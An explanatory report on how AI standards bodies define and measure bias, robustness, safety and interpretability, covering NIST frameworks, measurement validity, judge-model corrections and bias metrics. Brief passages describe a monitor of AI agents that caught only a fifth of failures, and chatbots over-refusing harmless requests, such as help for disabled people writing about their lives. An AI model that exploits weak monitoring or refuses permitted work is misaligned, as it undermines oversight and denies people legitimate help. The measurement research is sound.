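# Defining and measuring bias, robustness, safety and interpretability for AI standards

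## What a standard is, and why these characteristics are called socio-technical

Technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI) are published documents in which experts agree on common terms, test methods and requirements for AI systems. Governments and international organisations want these systems to be unbiased, robust (able to keep performing when conditions change), safe, and interpretable (producing output that people can make sense of). These are policy terms, and a company that wants to show it has met them, or a regulator that wants to check, needs something more exact. Both tend to look to standards for it. Writing such standards is hard because none of the four terms describes software in isolation.

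Consider a program that screens CVs by scoring each one from 0 to 100. Its provider (the company that develops and supplies it) trained it on ten years of hiring decisions at accounting firms. Two deployers (organisations that use an AI system in their own work) buy the same version. One is another accounting firm, where a recruiter reads every application and uses the score as a second opinion. The other is a hospital group abroad, which uses the score to shortlist nurses and rejects everyone who scores below 60 before anyone reads their application.

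More of the hospital's applicants have taken career breaks or hold foreign qualifications. Both are rare in the training data, so scores may be lower for women and migrants than they were at the accounting firm. The system performed consistently on typed CVs, but its performance drops on the scanned forms the hospital also receives. A poor shortlist costs the accounting firm some money, but at the hospital it can put the wrong nurse on a ward. The firm's recruiter knows from experience that a high score means an applicant resembles people the firm hired before, while the hospital manager reads a score of 72 as a 72% chance that the applicant will be a good nurse. Bias, robustness, safety and interpretability have all changed even though the code is the same. These characteristics are called socio-technical because they depend on how a technical system interacts with people and institutions,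 not only on the software.

### Models and systems

Some of the confusion comes from uncertainty about what a test examines. The part of the CV tool that computes the score is an AI model. The provider has added code that extracts text from files, a screen for the recruiter and a setting for the cut-off, and the whole tool is an AI system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) propose roughly this distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. For today's neural networks, they write, a model consists of the trained parameters (the numbers set during training) and the architecture that arranges them, while a system consists of the model plus further components, including an interface for inputs and outputs.

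They proposed their own distinction between an AI system and an AI model because they found no settled one. They reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, and screened 896 academic papers and kept 37. Across the two searches, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and its near-synonyms, but only 43 of "AI model". Most of the official definitions derive from work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, and retain its ambiguities.

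The boundary between model and system matters because it determines who has to fix a problem. The European Union's AI Act gives separate duties to providers of models and providers of systems. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its underlying model, then let the service return once OpenAI had added disclosures. As Sun and colleagues point out, the remedy applied to the service, while the data may have stayed embedded in the model. By contrast, when a chatbot application called AlienChat produced obscene material, a Chinese court held the application's developers at fault rather than the maker of the underlying model, because system-level components had led the model to produce the material. In the case of the CV tool, a laboratory that tests the scoring model on clean text may learn very little about how the tool performs at a hospital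 that feeds it scanned CVs and sets the rejection threshold at 60.

### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from Guide 2, a vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts this definition. A standard is "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use, so as to bring the best achievable order to a given context. The requirements of consensus and approval exclude a company's internal safety policy, as well as a benchmark that one laboratory publishes, however many others adopt it. The definition also excludes physical measurement standards,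 such as a reference weight. Organisations mostly adopt standards by choice, but laws can rely on them. For example, those who follow European harmonised standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements.

Some standards only define vocabulary. ISO/IEC 22989:2022, on AI concepts and terminology, is the main one for this field. A test-method standard specifies how to measure something, so that two laboratories examining the same system obtain comparable numbers. ISO/IEC TS 4213:2022 does this for programs that sort items into classes. Process standards concern the organisation. For example, ISO/IEC 42001:2023 covers the management system a company should run around its AI, but sets no figure that the CV tool itself would have to reach. A performance standard would set such a figure, for example by requiring that the tool's error rates for men and for women differ by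 no more than a stated amount, and would leave the provider free to choose how to meet it.

NIST would prefer performance standards, because they prescribe outcomes and leave methods open. But performance standards need metrics, which are formulas that turn test observations into a score, and test-method standards have to supply those metrics first. NIST describes process standards as especially important until those metrics exist.

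Standards also differ in scope. Horizontal standards are meant for all sectors, and vertical ones for a single sector or application, such as healthcare or transport. NIST would like horizontal standards that sectors can adopt with little adaptation, but this is difficult for properties that depend on the setting. A horizontal standard on bias has to cover CV screening, credit scoring and tumour detection, so it can hardly specify which groups to compare or how large a gap between them to tolerate, whereas a vertical standard for recruitment could specify both.

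Four bodies come up constantly in this work:

- ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 is the AI subcommittee of the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology, and it writes mainly horizontal international standards.
- CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, which Europe's two main standards committees set up in 2020, adopts some of SC 42's documents and writes others to support EU law.
- IEEE, the engineers' professional association, has since 2016 run a series of projects, numbered from P7000, on questions where engineering meets ethics.
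- NIST is a government agency that publishes measurement research and voluntary frameworks, on which the standards committees then draw.

SC 42 has developed far fewer standards for test methods than for other subjects. In June 2024, NIST counted SC 42's projects and found that 3 of the 28 published and 4 of the 33 in progress dealt with measurement. The topics included classification performance, the robustness of neural networks and data quality. None dealt with monitoring or measuring the effects of deployed systems on society.

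### How the label spread

Four NIST documents, published over fifteen months, show the word "socio-technical" spreading from some of these properties to all of them.

NIST's *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (October 2021), a draft for discussion, tried to reconcile the lists of desirable properties from the OECD, the EU and a US executive order by sorting the properties into three groups. It classed accuracy, reliability, robustness and resilience to attack as technical attributes. NIST reasoned that designers control these directly and can measure them largely automatically, so in principle one measure could serve every domain. It classed explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety and the management of bias as socio-technical attributes, because people have to judge them. It classed fairness, accountability and transparency as guiding principles, values that depend too heavily on context to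 be measured consistently across domains.

NIST classed robustness as technical, and safety and interpretability as socio-technical. It addressed the demand that a system be unbiased in two places, treating bias as something to manage and fairness as a principle above it. NIST supported its classification of safety with an example from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration convenes expert panels to decide what counts as safe for an innovative device. The panels judge safety, which no instrument can measure, relative to the state of the art and to what society expects.

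The groups already overlapped in that first draft. NIST named privacy as a guiding value in one passage and as a socio-technical attribute in another. It also defined a robust model as one that works in settings beyond those of its training, and warned against "off label" use, a medical term for use outside the approved purpose. But designers have no direct control over whether deployers use a system off label, as the hospital in the example above did when it bought a tool built for accountants. NIST even conceded in the draft that people must choose which technical measures suit a task and what scores to require on them.

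NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), in its initial draft of that March, kept the three groups and left all four properties where they were. The contrast became sharper in the wording: socio-technical characteristics "cannot yet be measured through an automated process". Yet the details kept crossing the line. NIST wrote that psychometric instruments, such as psychologists' questionnaires, can readily measure how many users read an output in one way or another, which is a measurement of something on the socio-technical side. And it called the acceptable threshold for accuracy, a technical characteristic, highly dependent on context. (A threshold is the value of a metric at which a requirement counts as met.)

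The Responsible AI Institute (RAII), a non-profit organisation that was then testing its own assessment scheme on real uses of AI, also sent comments. Its reviewer doubted that separating technical from socio-technical characteristics added anything, since people's design choices shape the technical properties as well. The reviewer also rejected the inference that statistics were enough to assess the technical characteristics, while the socio-technical ones could be assessed only by reviewing procedures, and wanted bias moved to the technical side. The objection has merit. Bias is at least partly open to automatic measurement, since one can compute a difference in selection rates between men and women, and a taxonomy that implies otherwise discourages people from measuring it.

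By August NIST had dropped the three groups. The second draft of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) described AI systems themselves as "socio-technical in nature", products of human, organisational and technical factors together. But it said only that many of the characteristics were directly connected to social dynamics, giving bias, fairness, interpretability and privacy as examples. NIST finished the framework in January 2023. The chapter that defines the characteristics, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), states that "all characteristics are socio-technical system attributes", and adds that a developer and a deployer may see the same characteristic differently.

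The definition of robustness changed along with the label. In March 2022, robustness meant low sensitivity to uncontrolled variations. By 2023, it also required a system in an unexpected setting to behave in ways that minimise potential harm to people. An engineer can check sensitivity by altering inputs and watching the outputs, but checking whether a system minimises harm requires knowing who is present in the unexpected setting and what would hurt them.

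The wider label is more accurate, but because it calls every characteristic socio-technical, it no longer separates easy cases from hard ones. A standards committee could use the 2021 scheme, despite its faults, to tell which properties a laboratory could probably test by machine and which would need people.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is now under revision. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The list of characteristics remains in use, and in April 2026 NIST based a planned guide for operators of critical infrastructure on it. The name of the field is also changing in US documents. In November, NIST (2026) announced a draft report on attacks against machine learning and wrote "Super Intelligence (SI)" where its earlier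 publications have "AI".

### The Seoul Statement

On 2 December 2025, at a summit in Seoul, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, took up the term "socio-technical" in a joint statement with four commitments. They promised to "actively incorporate socio-technical dimensions in standards development", to deepen understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other, to strengthen a community of many kinds of participants, and to work with companies on training and capacity. ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) reproduces the statement. Their reason for the first commitment is close to NIST's: the benefits and impact of AI depend on the context in which it is developed and deployed, and on how it interacts with people, organisations, the environment and society.

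About 270 people from 49 countries attended, fewer than the 300 from 65 countries that ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) had announced on the opening day. The statement matters mainly because two of its three signatories are SC 42's parent organisations. It contains no metric, deadline or instruction to a particular committee.

It will also be difficult to tell whether the commitment has any effect. Most standards bodies do not track what their documents achieve after publication, and NIST considers the available figures, such as downloads and sales, loose proxies at best. A report NIST published in 2026 sketches one possible remedy, in which developers of a standard would set out beforehand how the work is supposed to lead to its intended results, then measure the steps before, during and after development. The report does not present this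 process as a definitive method.

### Which topics are ready

A committee that accepts the socio-technical view still has to decide what to work on first. In its 2024 plan, NIST sorted topics into three tiers of priority. It weighed whether experts and other interested parties had identified a well-defined and widely recognised need for an international standard, and whether participation from around the world was likely to produce the standard faster or make it better, more relevant or more widely adopted. It also weighed whether timely delivery mattered, for instance because other standards would build on this one, and whether the underlying science existed or was within reach.

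NIST applied these criteria by qualitative judgement and acknowledged that the field still needed a rigorous way to assess readiness. The scientific criterion is the main one separating the tiers, since NIST describes the topics in every tier as needed. NIST had reason to give it that weight, because a standard written before the science is ready may be useless or even technically incoherent, and if a government makes it mandatory, it can hold back innovation for little benefit. Delay also causes problems, because the technology moves on and established firms build their products around their own practices. As a compromise, NIST suggests first publishing guidelines and technical reports, which take less time and are less binding.

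| Tier | Topics | Which of the four properties |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology; testing methods and metrics; origins of digital content; risk management; security and privacy; transparency between developers and deployers; training data; incident response | Bias testing is ready; safety testing needs more study |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work | Energy and other resource use of models; conformity assessment; test datasets | None |
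| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; the arrangement of work between people and AI; hardware performance | Interpretability |

The top tier is less uniform than its title suggests, because NIST gave each topic a single place even where parts of it were immature. Safety testing, for example, sits under "testing methods and metrics", among the things that merit accelerated study. NIST was not yet sure which approaches to testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV, its name for all the work of assessing a system) work best for safety risks. It had similar doubts about red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults, and about evaluating effects on people in realistic settings.

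Interpretability is in the bottom tier for a different reason. Researchers have proposed many techniques for explaining what a model does, but they lack evidence on how useful each one is and for what purpose. NIST suggested that standards writers consider whether testing and transparency might bring similar benefits without these techniques. Robustness has no tier of its own. Part of it falls under security, where NIST saw a technical foundation for standards against deliberate attacks on AI systems. SC 42 had already published a method for assessing the robustness of neural networks by mathematical proof.

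These judgements date from mid-2024. Dunietz, Latonero and Roberts (2025) reissued *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* the following April with only minor editorial updates. AI has changed a great deal since, and NIST expected that readiness would need reassessment.

Bias shows that a property can depend heavily on people and still be ready for standardisation. In March 2022 NIST listed it with interpretability among the characteristics that no automated process could yet measure. Two years later the two were at opposite ends of the ranking because researchers had done more groundwork on bias, including a NIST special publication. However, NIST called only the practice of testing for bias ready. A committee could now specify how the hospital should compare shortlisting rates between groups of nurses, but under the 2023 framework the threshold for an acceptable gap remains a matter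 of human judgement.

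## How a disputed concept is turned into something measurable

A committee has to decide that bias means unequal shortlisting before it can tell the hospital how to compare shortlisting rates. Social scientists have long had the same problem with concepts such as democracy and socioeconomic status, which nobody can observe directly and people define differently. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides the route from such a concept to a number into four levels: the background concept, the systematised concept, the measuring procedure and the scores. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts this scheme to generative AI. Its main example is a chatbot whose evaluators want to know how much of its output demeans social groups.

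### The four levels

The background concept is everything that people mean by a word. A few concepts, such as "triangle", have one meaning that everybody accepts, but others, including democracy and fairness, are contested because informed people hold different and sometimes incompatible views of what they are. "Demeaning text" is contested too, since people can disagree about which groups to consider and what demeans them. At this level, committee members risk mistaking their use of the same word for agreement. Anyone with a stake in the matter can join the argument about what a concept means. Adcock and Collier advise each side to defend its choice of meaning by the purpose of the measurement, rather than insist that the concept "really" means one thing.

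The systematised concept is one explicit definition, chosen from that range, that connects the concept to things people can observe. Wallach and colleagues pick three groups (women, people over 40 and people with disabilities) and define demeaning text by particular patterns of language, such as likening a group to an animal, an object or a disease. The extent of demeaning text in an answer is the number of times these patterns occur in it. Such a definition can leave out important things. These patterns do not cover slurs, for example, and people with disabilities might object that they also leave out calling disabled people "inspirational". They can raise that objection without reading any code, which is the main reason Wallach and colleagues want developers to write the definition down as a separate step.

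Developers often skip the step of making a broad definition precise before building a test. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, go almost directly from a broad definition to a test. Their crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas of what a stereotype is, and may have disagreed about, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one.

Operationalisation is the work of designing the procedure that produces a number. For demeaning text, someone has to choose who labels the answers, write their instructions and build the software that adds up the counts. Sociolinguists are good at spotting patterns of language, members of the groups concerned can draw on experience, and crowdworkers are cheap but need more training. A bug might drop one pattern from the total, but a badly chosen proxy does more damage. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs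 and Wallach, 2019) describes models that US healthcare organisations use to select patients for extra support. The support is meant for people with the greatest need for care, but many of the models predict the cost of care instead. A patient who has trouble getting treatment costs less than an equally ill patient with good access, and so appears to need less care. Engineers and statisticians can dispute such a choice most easily, because most other people find the code and the labelling rules hard to follow.

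Scores are the results of applying the procedure to actual cases. The choice of cases matters because a chatbot's answers to polite questions are weak evidence of how it responds to provocation. The same score can also mean different things in different settings. Adcock and Collier mention surveys in which some groups tend to choose extreme answers and others moderate ones, so an apparent difference in opinion may partly be a difference in answering style.

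People affected by a measurement usually object at this last level, because the score is what they see. Adcock and Collier imagine a researcher who questions whether Mexico, before its change of ruling party in 2000, deserved 5 out of 10 for democracy. The researcher may think the procedure misapplied the definition, or may reject the definition itself. Better data can settle only a dispute about the procedure. Similarly, a nurses' union that disputes a favourable bias score for the CV tool might think the auditors miscounted, or might deny that equal shortlisting rates mean the tool is unbiased.

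Scores can also lead people to revise a definition. Some countries in Central and South America scored high on democracy because they held free elections, although their elected governments had little authority over the military. Many scholars responded by expanding their definition of democracy to require that elected governments have effective power to govern.

### Reliability and validity

Measurement reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Psychometrics, the study of psychological and educational testing, gives it an exact form. Each observed score is the sum of a true score and a random error. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores, the variances (a measure of how widely numbers spread) add up too, and so

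reliability = variance of true scores / variance of observed scores

The ratio runs from 0, where the scores are all random error, to 1, where they contain none. Nobody can observe true scores, so testers often estimate the ratio by measuring everything twice. If the errors on the two occasions are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the ratio.

Suppose the CV tool's score for the same applicant varies with the layout of the CV, and this error has a variance of 25. If the accounting firm's applicants differ a lot, with a true variance of 100, reliability is 100/125, or 0.8. If the nurses who apply to the hospital are more alike, with a true variance of 25, reliability is 25/50, or 0.5, although the tool's error is the same. A standard that required a reliability of 0.8 would therefore have to specify the population as well as the tool.

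Low reliability can be a sign of a deeper fault. Jacobs and Wallach describe the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience. A statistical model of teacher effectiveness, based on changes in pupils' test results, gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although his teaching can hardly have changed that much.

High reliability does not show that a score is right. If scanning takes ten points off every nurse's score, the ratio stays the same, because a constant shift does not change the variance. This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusions people draw from it. Adcock and Collier found 37 adjectives that scholars had attached to "validity", and they prefer to treat the various kinds as types of evidence for a single property. Five of these types are especially useful for AI.

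A measurement has content validity if it covers the whole concept and nothing else. COMPAS, a program used in US courts to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. That definition includes false arrests and omits crimes that do not lead to an arrest.

A measurement has convergent validity if it agrees with other measurements of the same concept that have already proved sound. A model of the kind that rated Clifford gave a low score to Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, though her principal, her colleagues and her pupils' parents thought her excellent. But agreement with a flawed measurement doesn't establish validity. Another program that counted arrests would probably agree with COMPAS and have the same fault.

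Discriminant validity requires that scores not correlate with things they should be unrelated to. Wallach and colleagues cite evidence that results on some tests of mathematical reasoning correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a system's training data. If the system reasoned its way to the answers, its scores should not depend on that frequency.

To have predictive validity, scores must predict related facts that were not used in the measurement. The healthcare models had poor predictive validity. Researchers who examined one of them found that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health, and that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black.

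Consequential validity concerns what happens when people use the scores. If a provider blocks every answer with a high count of demeaning patterns, the chatbot may refuse to help people with disabilities who want to write about their own lives. The psychologist Messick, who introduced the idea, argued that consequences are fundamental to validity, although this looks more like a question of policy than of measurement.

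Adcock and Collier apply the word "validity" only to the link between the scores and the systematised concept. They exclude the choice of definition because the validity of a measure would then vary with each meaning of a contested concept. Wallach and colleagues test the definition's validity as well. Their wider usage suits standards better, since a committee could otherwise adopt a very narrow definition of safety and then correctly show that its test measures that definition well.

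### What metrology has and AI lacks

Metrology, the science of measurement, can check a result more rigorously by tracing the quantity to a physical reference through an unbroken chain of calibrations, each with a stated uncertainty. For example, an inspector checks a shop's scale with a set of weights, a laboratory checks those weights against more accurate ones, and the chain continues to the definition of the kilogram, which has been based on a fixed value of the Planck constant since 2019. If two shops in different countries get different weights for the same bag of rice, they can check each scale's chain of calibrations to find the fault.

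Physical measurement also involves choices. As Jacobs and Wallach point out, people who measure height have to decide whether shoes and hair count, and for a wheelchair user, sitting height may matter more than standing height. But once they decide, they can repeat the measurement, and the average will approach the true height if the ruler has no systematic error.

A few properties of AI systems, such as the electricity they use, are traceable in this way, but fairness, safety and interpretability are not, because they have no unit and no laboratory holds an object of known fairness that others could use to calibrate their tests. If two laboratories run the same benchmark on the same model and get the same score, this shows only that the procedure is repeatable. Wallach and colleagues write that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally accepted labels against which evaluators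 could check their scores. Evaluators usually use human judgement instead. For example, they have a panel label some answers as harmful or harmless, then treat the labels as the truth. A different panel might label the same answers differently, and no higher reference exists to settle which panel is right.

### Correcting an imperfect judge

Human labels are also expensive, so developers often have one language model, the judge, grade the answers of another. The judge makes mistakes, so the share of answers it flags usually differs from the share that people would call harmful. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

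Suppose a judge flags 30 of 1,000 chatbot answers as harmful. On answers that people have labelled, it catches 90% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and clears 98% of the harmless ones (its specificity). The flagged share consists of the harmful answers it catches and the harmless answers it flags by mistake:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives

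true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these numbers, the result is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.01 / 0.88, or about 1.1% rather than 3%. About 11 of the 1,000 answers are harmful, and the judge catches 10 of them. It also flags 2% of the other 989, or about 20 answers, so two thirds of its flags are false alarms. This judge overstates the share of harmful answers when the true share is below about 17%, and understates it when the true share is higher.

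The corrected figure is less certain than it looks, because the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose they come from 200 harmful and 200 harmless answers that people labelled. The 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend then runs from 0 to about 3.5%, which still includes the uncorrected 3%. Most of its width comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate, so having people label more harmless answers would narrow it most. Lee and colleagues suggest using a small pilot sample to decide how many answers of each kind to label.

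The correction sometimes fails. If the judge in the example flagged only 15 answers, fewer than the roughly 20 false alarms expected, the formula would give a negative share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the same correction to a program that decides whether two reviewers' comments on a scientific paper are similar. The correction is valid there only if the program finds at least 3.2% of pairs similar, and the researchers set results below that limit to zero.

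A judge that misses most problems is worse still. *Catching One in Five* (2026) covers a judge that monitored AI agents carrying out transactions and found only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one batch it flagged nothing, which left no signal to correct. A provider could truthfully report this result as "no failures found", but it would not show whether the agents had failed.

Comparing two chatbots adds another difficulty, because a judge may be better at grading one than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. This is the formula's denominator, 0.88 in the example above. Fiedler had two judges grade answers to biology questions from two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. One judge's quality was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, little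 better than chance. A comparison that used a single calibration for both models gave the wrong ranking with high confidence.

A test-method standard that allows judge models should therefore require human labels for each system being compared, at least until evaluators have shown that the judge's error rates are similar across those systems. Even then, the corrected rate only estimates what human labellers would have found. If the labellers used a poor definition of harm, the corrected rate will reflect that definition.

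### How well benchmarks measure what they name

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how far developers of language-model benchmarks deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and narrowed them to 2,189 by keyword. A language model screened out unsuitable papers, leaving 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers selected 445 benchmarks and answered 21 questions about each.

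Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they measured. But the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested, so only about two in five of all the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. "Harmlessness" is one contested target they cite. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and without these a reader cannot tell whether one model's narrow lead over another is more than chance. About half of the benchmarks (53.4%) offered some evidence of validity, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

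Another weakness was taking questions from convenient sources. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that borrows questions from a mathematics exam taken without calculators. The examiners will have chosen numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the results do not predict how well a model handles larger numbers.

The review's percentages are best read as approximate, because two reviewers who independently assessed a sample of 46 papers had an average agreement of 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some influential ones. Another review, for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, raised similar concerns. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), it found nine systemic problems in AI benchmarking, including failures of validity, misaligned incentives and the risk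 of gaming.

A benchmark can have a careful definition and still measure something other than what it defines. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, set aside eight benchmarks with unusable results, and compared how the rest ranked the models. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks of capabilities such as reasoning mostly did, but among benchmarks for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content, the correlations were often close to zero or negative.

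Accuracy on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, may partly reflect how well a model reasons. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because of prejudice or because it reasons badly. When the models tested were ranked by BBQ accuracy, the order was closer to their ranking on the reasoning benchmarks than on the other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model. A standard that set a minimum BBQ accuracy could therefore certify a model as unbiased because it reasons well.

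Desai and colleagues distinguished three ways of scoring a benchmark: multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a judge model. Sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did.

Weak correlation alone does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Doctors assess newborn babies with the Apgar score, which adds up five signs that need not correlate, and safety may likewise consist of several separate properties. But if it does, a single "safety score" does not show which of them a system has, and two safety benchmarks are not interchangeable. Some benchmarks also measured exactly what their designers intended. Benchmarks for over-refusal, which means rejecting harmless requests, ranked models in nearly the opposite order to benchmarks for refusal, as expected if cautious models reject more harmless requests.

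### Concepts that resist a number

Some critics argue that certain concepts lose their meaning when people reduce them to a number, even with better definitions and statistics. Jacobs and Wallach, who favour measurement in general, make a version of this argument about fairness. The usual fairness metrics compare groups within a single system, while many accounts of fairness concern justice in the society around it. Jacobs and Wallach cite four ways of understanding equal opportunity and think that such metrics could capture at most one or two. The hospital could shortlist men and women at equal rates and still reject hundreds of people whose applications nobody had read. Calling the tool "fair" because the rates are equal could then discourage anyone from looking further.

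NIST's *Outline* (2025), which sets out a planned standard on testing and evaluation, suggests that evaluators can often assess a concept without fully operationalising it. For example, they could break user satisfaction down into detailed metrics for automated testing, or leave it abstract and ask users in a survey. NIST accepts that leaving a concept abstract can cost more, take longer and reduce validity, precision and reliability. It adds that simplifying a concept may make results more consistent but less informative, which also harms validity.

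The survey imposes no narrow definition, so each respondent supplies their own, much as the crowdworkers did for the stereotyping benchmarks. This is acceptable for satisfaction, because what matters is how users feel. It works less well for safety, because a patient may feel safe on a ward where the tool has helped to place the wrong nurse.

NIST also concedes that evaluation may never fully resolve some heavily debated issues, including some about ethical behaviour. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends that developers map what they cannot measure as well as what they can. NIST's *Measure*, part of the guidance that accompanies its risk framework, similarly states that organisations should document the characteristics they will not or cannot measure, and give their reasons. An auditor could check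 whether they had done so. Under this approach, the hospital's report could give the shortlisting rates for men and women, and state that nobody had assessed whether it is fair to reject people without reading their applications.

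## Bias as systematic error and as unfair difference between groups

Standards writers use "bias" to mean a systematic error in an estimate, any systematic difference in how a system treats people or things, or only those differences that are harmful or unwanted. A system can be biased in one sense but not another, so a test result means little unless the tester specifies which sense it concerns.

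### Three meanings of bias

Statisticians use "bias" for a kind of error. ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), defines statistical bias as a "consistent numerical offset in an estimate relative to the true underlying value". The ten points that scanning might take off every nurse's score are such an offset, and testing more nurses would not reduce it. To measure the offset, a tester needs the true value or a good substitute for it. Nobody knows how good a nurse will be at the job when she applies, so testers usually use records such as later performance reviews, which exist only for the people the hospital hired.

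TR 24027 defines bias in general much more broadly, as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others". Treatment includes perceiving, predicting and deciding. Bias in this sense is often useful. The hospital wants the CV tool to treat applicants who have a nursing licence differently from those who don't, and a tool that treated everyone alike could not help it choose. ISO/IEC therefore use "bias" mainly for what goes into a system, and "unfairness" for its effects on society. They describe fair treatment as treatment that respects established facts, beliefs and norms and is free of favouritism and unjust discrimination. This description would be hard to turn into a test, partly because established norms have sometimes been discriminatory.

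Most people use "bias" to mean harmful or unwanted bias. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), issued as NIST Special Publication 1270, describes two forms of it that US courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a rule which looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A tool that penalises career breaks could have a disparate impact on women even if it had no information about anyone's sex. Schwartz and colleagues add that US regulators and courts have no uniform way of measuring impermissible bias.

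Facebook's delivery of job advertisements illustrates the difference between these meanings. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026) describes an investigation by Global Witness, a campaign group. The investigation found that women in France made up 93% of the audience for preschool-teaching jobs and 6% of the audience for jobs as mechanics, although the advertisements targeted neither sex. Equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found this discriminatory in 2025. Meta, Facebook's owner, replied that it uses algorithms to reach the people most interested, as a sports brand does when it advertises in a sports magazine. That may be a good defence against a charge of statistical bias, since the predictions of interest could be accurate, but even accurate predictions would not answer the complaint that women rarely saw the mechanics' jobs.

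Reducing one kind of bias can increase another, as ISO/IEC point out. Suppose the provider of the CV tool adds points for applicants with career breaks, to offset past employers' prejudice. The new scores may be fairer, but they will predict less accurately what those employers would have decided. An auditor who checked only that accuracy would report that the tool had become more biased.

### Where bias comes from

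Schwartz and colleagues divide the sources of AI bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational. Systemic bias comes from the way institutions work and can occur without anyone being prejudiced. For example, if a hospital promotes only full-time staff to senior posts, fewer women will have senior posts on their CVs. Human bias comes from the way people think. A recruiter may prefer applicants who resemble her, and a manager may trust a score of 72 over her own reading of a CV, which is called automation bias. Statistical and computational bias comes from data and algorithms, such as training data that contain few foreign qualifications.

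Engineers have concentrated on the last of these, for instance by making datasets more representative, and Schwartz and colleagues think engineers overlook the other two. The three categories are useful mainly for finding a remedy. More data will probably help if the tool's scores for foreign-trained nurses are too low because its training data include few of them. But if the scores are low because past managers refused to hire such nurses, more data of the same sort will only make the tool better at reproducing those refusals.

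The categories don't provide a way to measure bias, and a single gap in shortlisting rates can have all these causes at once. Schwartz and colleagues also warn that the risk of bias cannot be reduced to zero. So a standard has to specify first which difference to measure, and then how large a difference is tolerable.

### Four ways to compare two groups

Napolitano illustrates the choice with job candidates who wear either blue or red shoes. Suppose 100 of each apply to the hospital, and 50 of the blue-shoe candidates and 20 of the red-shoe candidates are qualified. A group's base rate is the share of its members who truly have the property being predicted, so the base rates here are 50% and 20%. In each group, the CV tool selects 80% of the qualified candidates and mistakenly selects 10% of the unqualified ones.

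| | Blue shoes | Red shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Qualified but rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Unqualified but selected | 5 | 8 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 45 | 72 |
| All selected | 45 | 24 |

The simplest metric compares how often each group succeeds:

selection-rate ratio = lower selection rate / higher selection rate

Here the ratio is 24% / 45%, or 0.53. A ratio of 1 means that the groups succeed equally often, which is called demographic parity. US federal agencies adopted guidelines in 1978 that treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact, and the tool fails that test. The four-fifths threshold is a rule of thumb, and an employer can still defend a selection method by showing that it relates to the job. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but the order did not repeal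 the statutes under which private plaintiffs sue.

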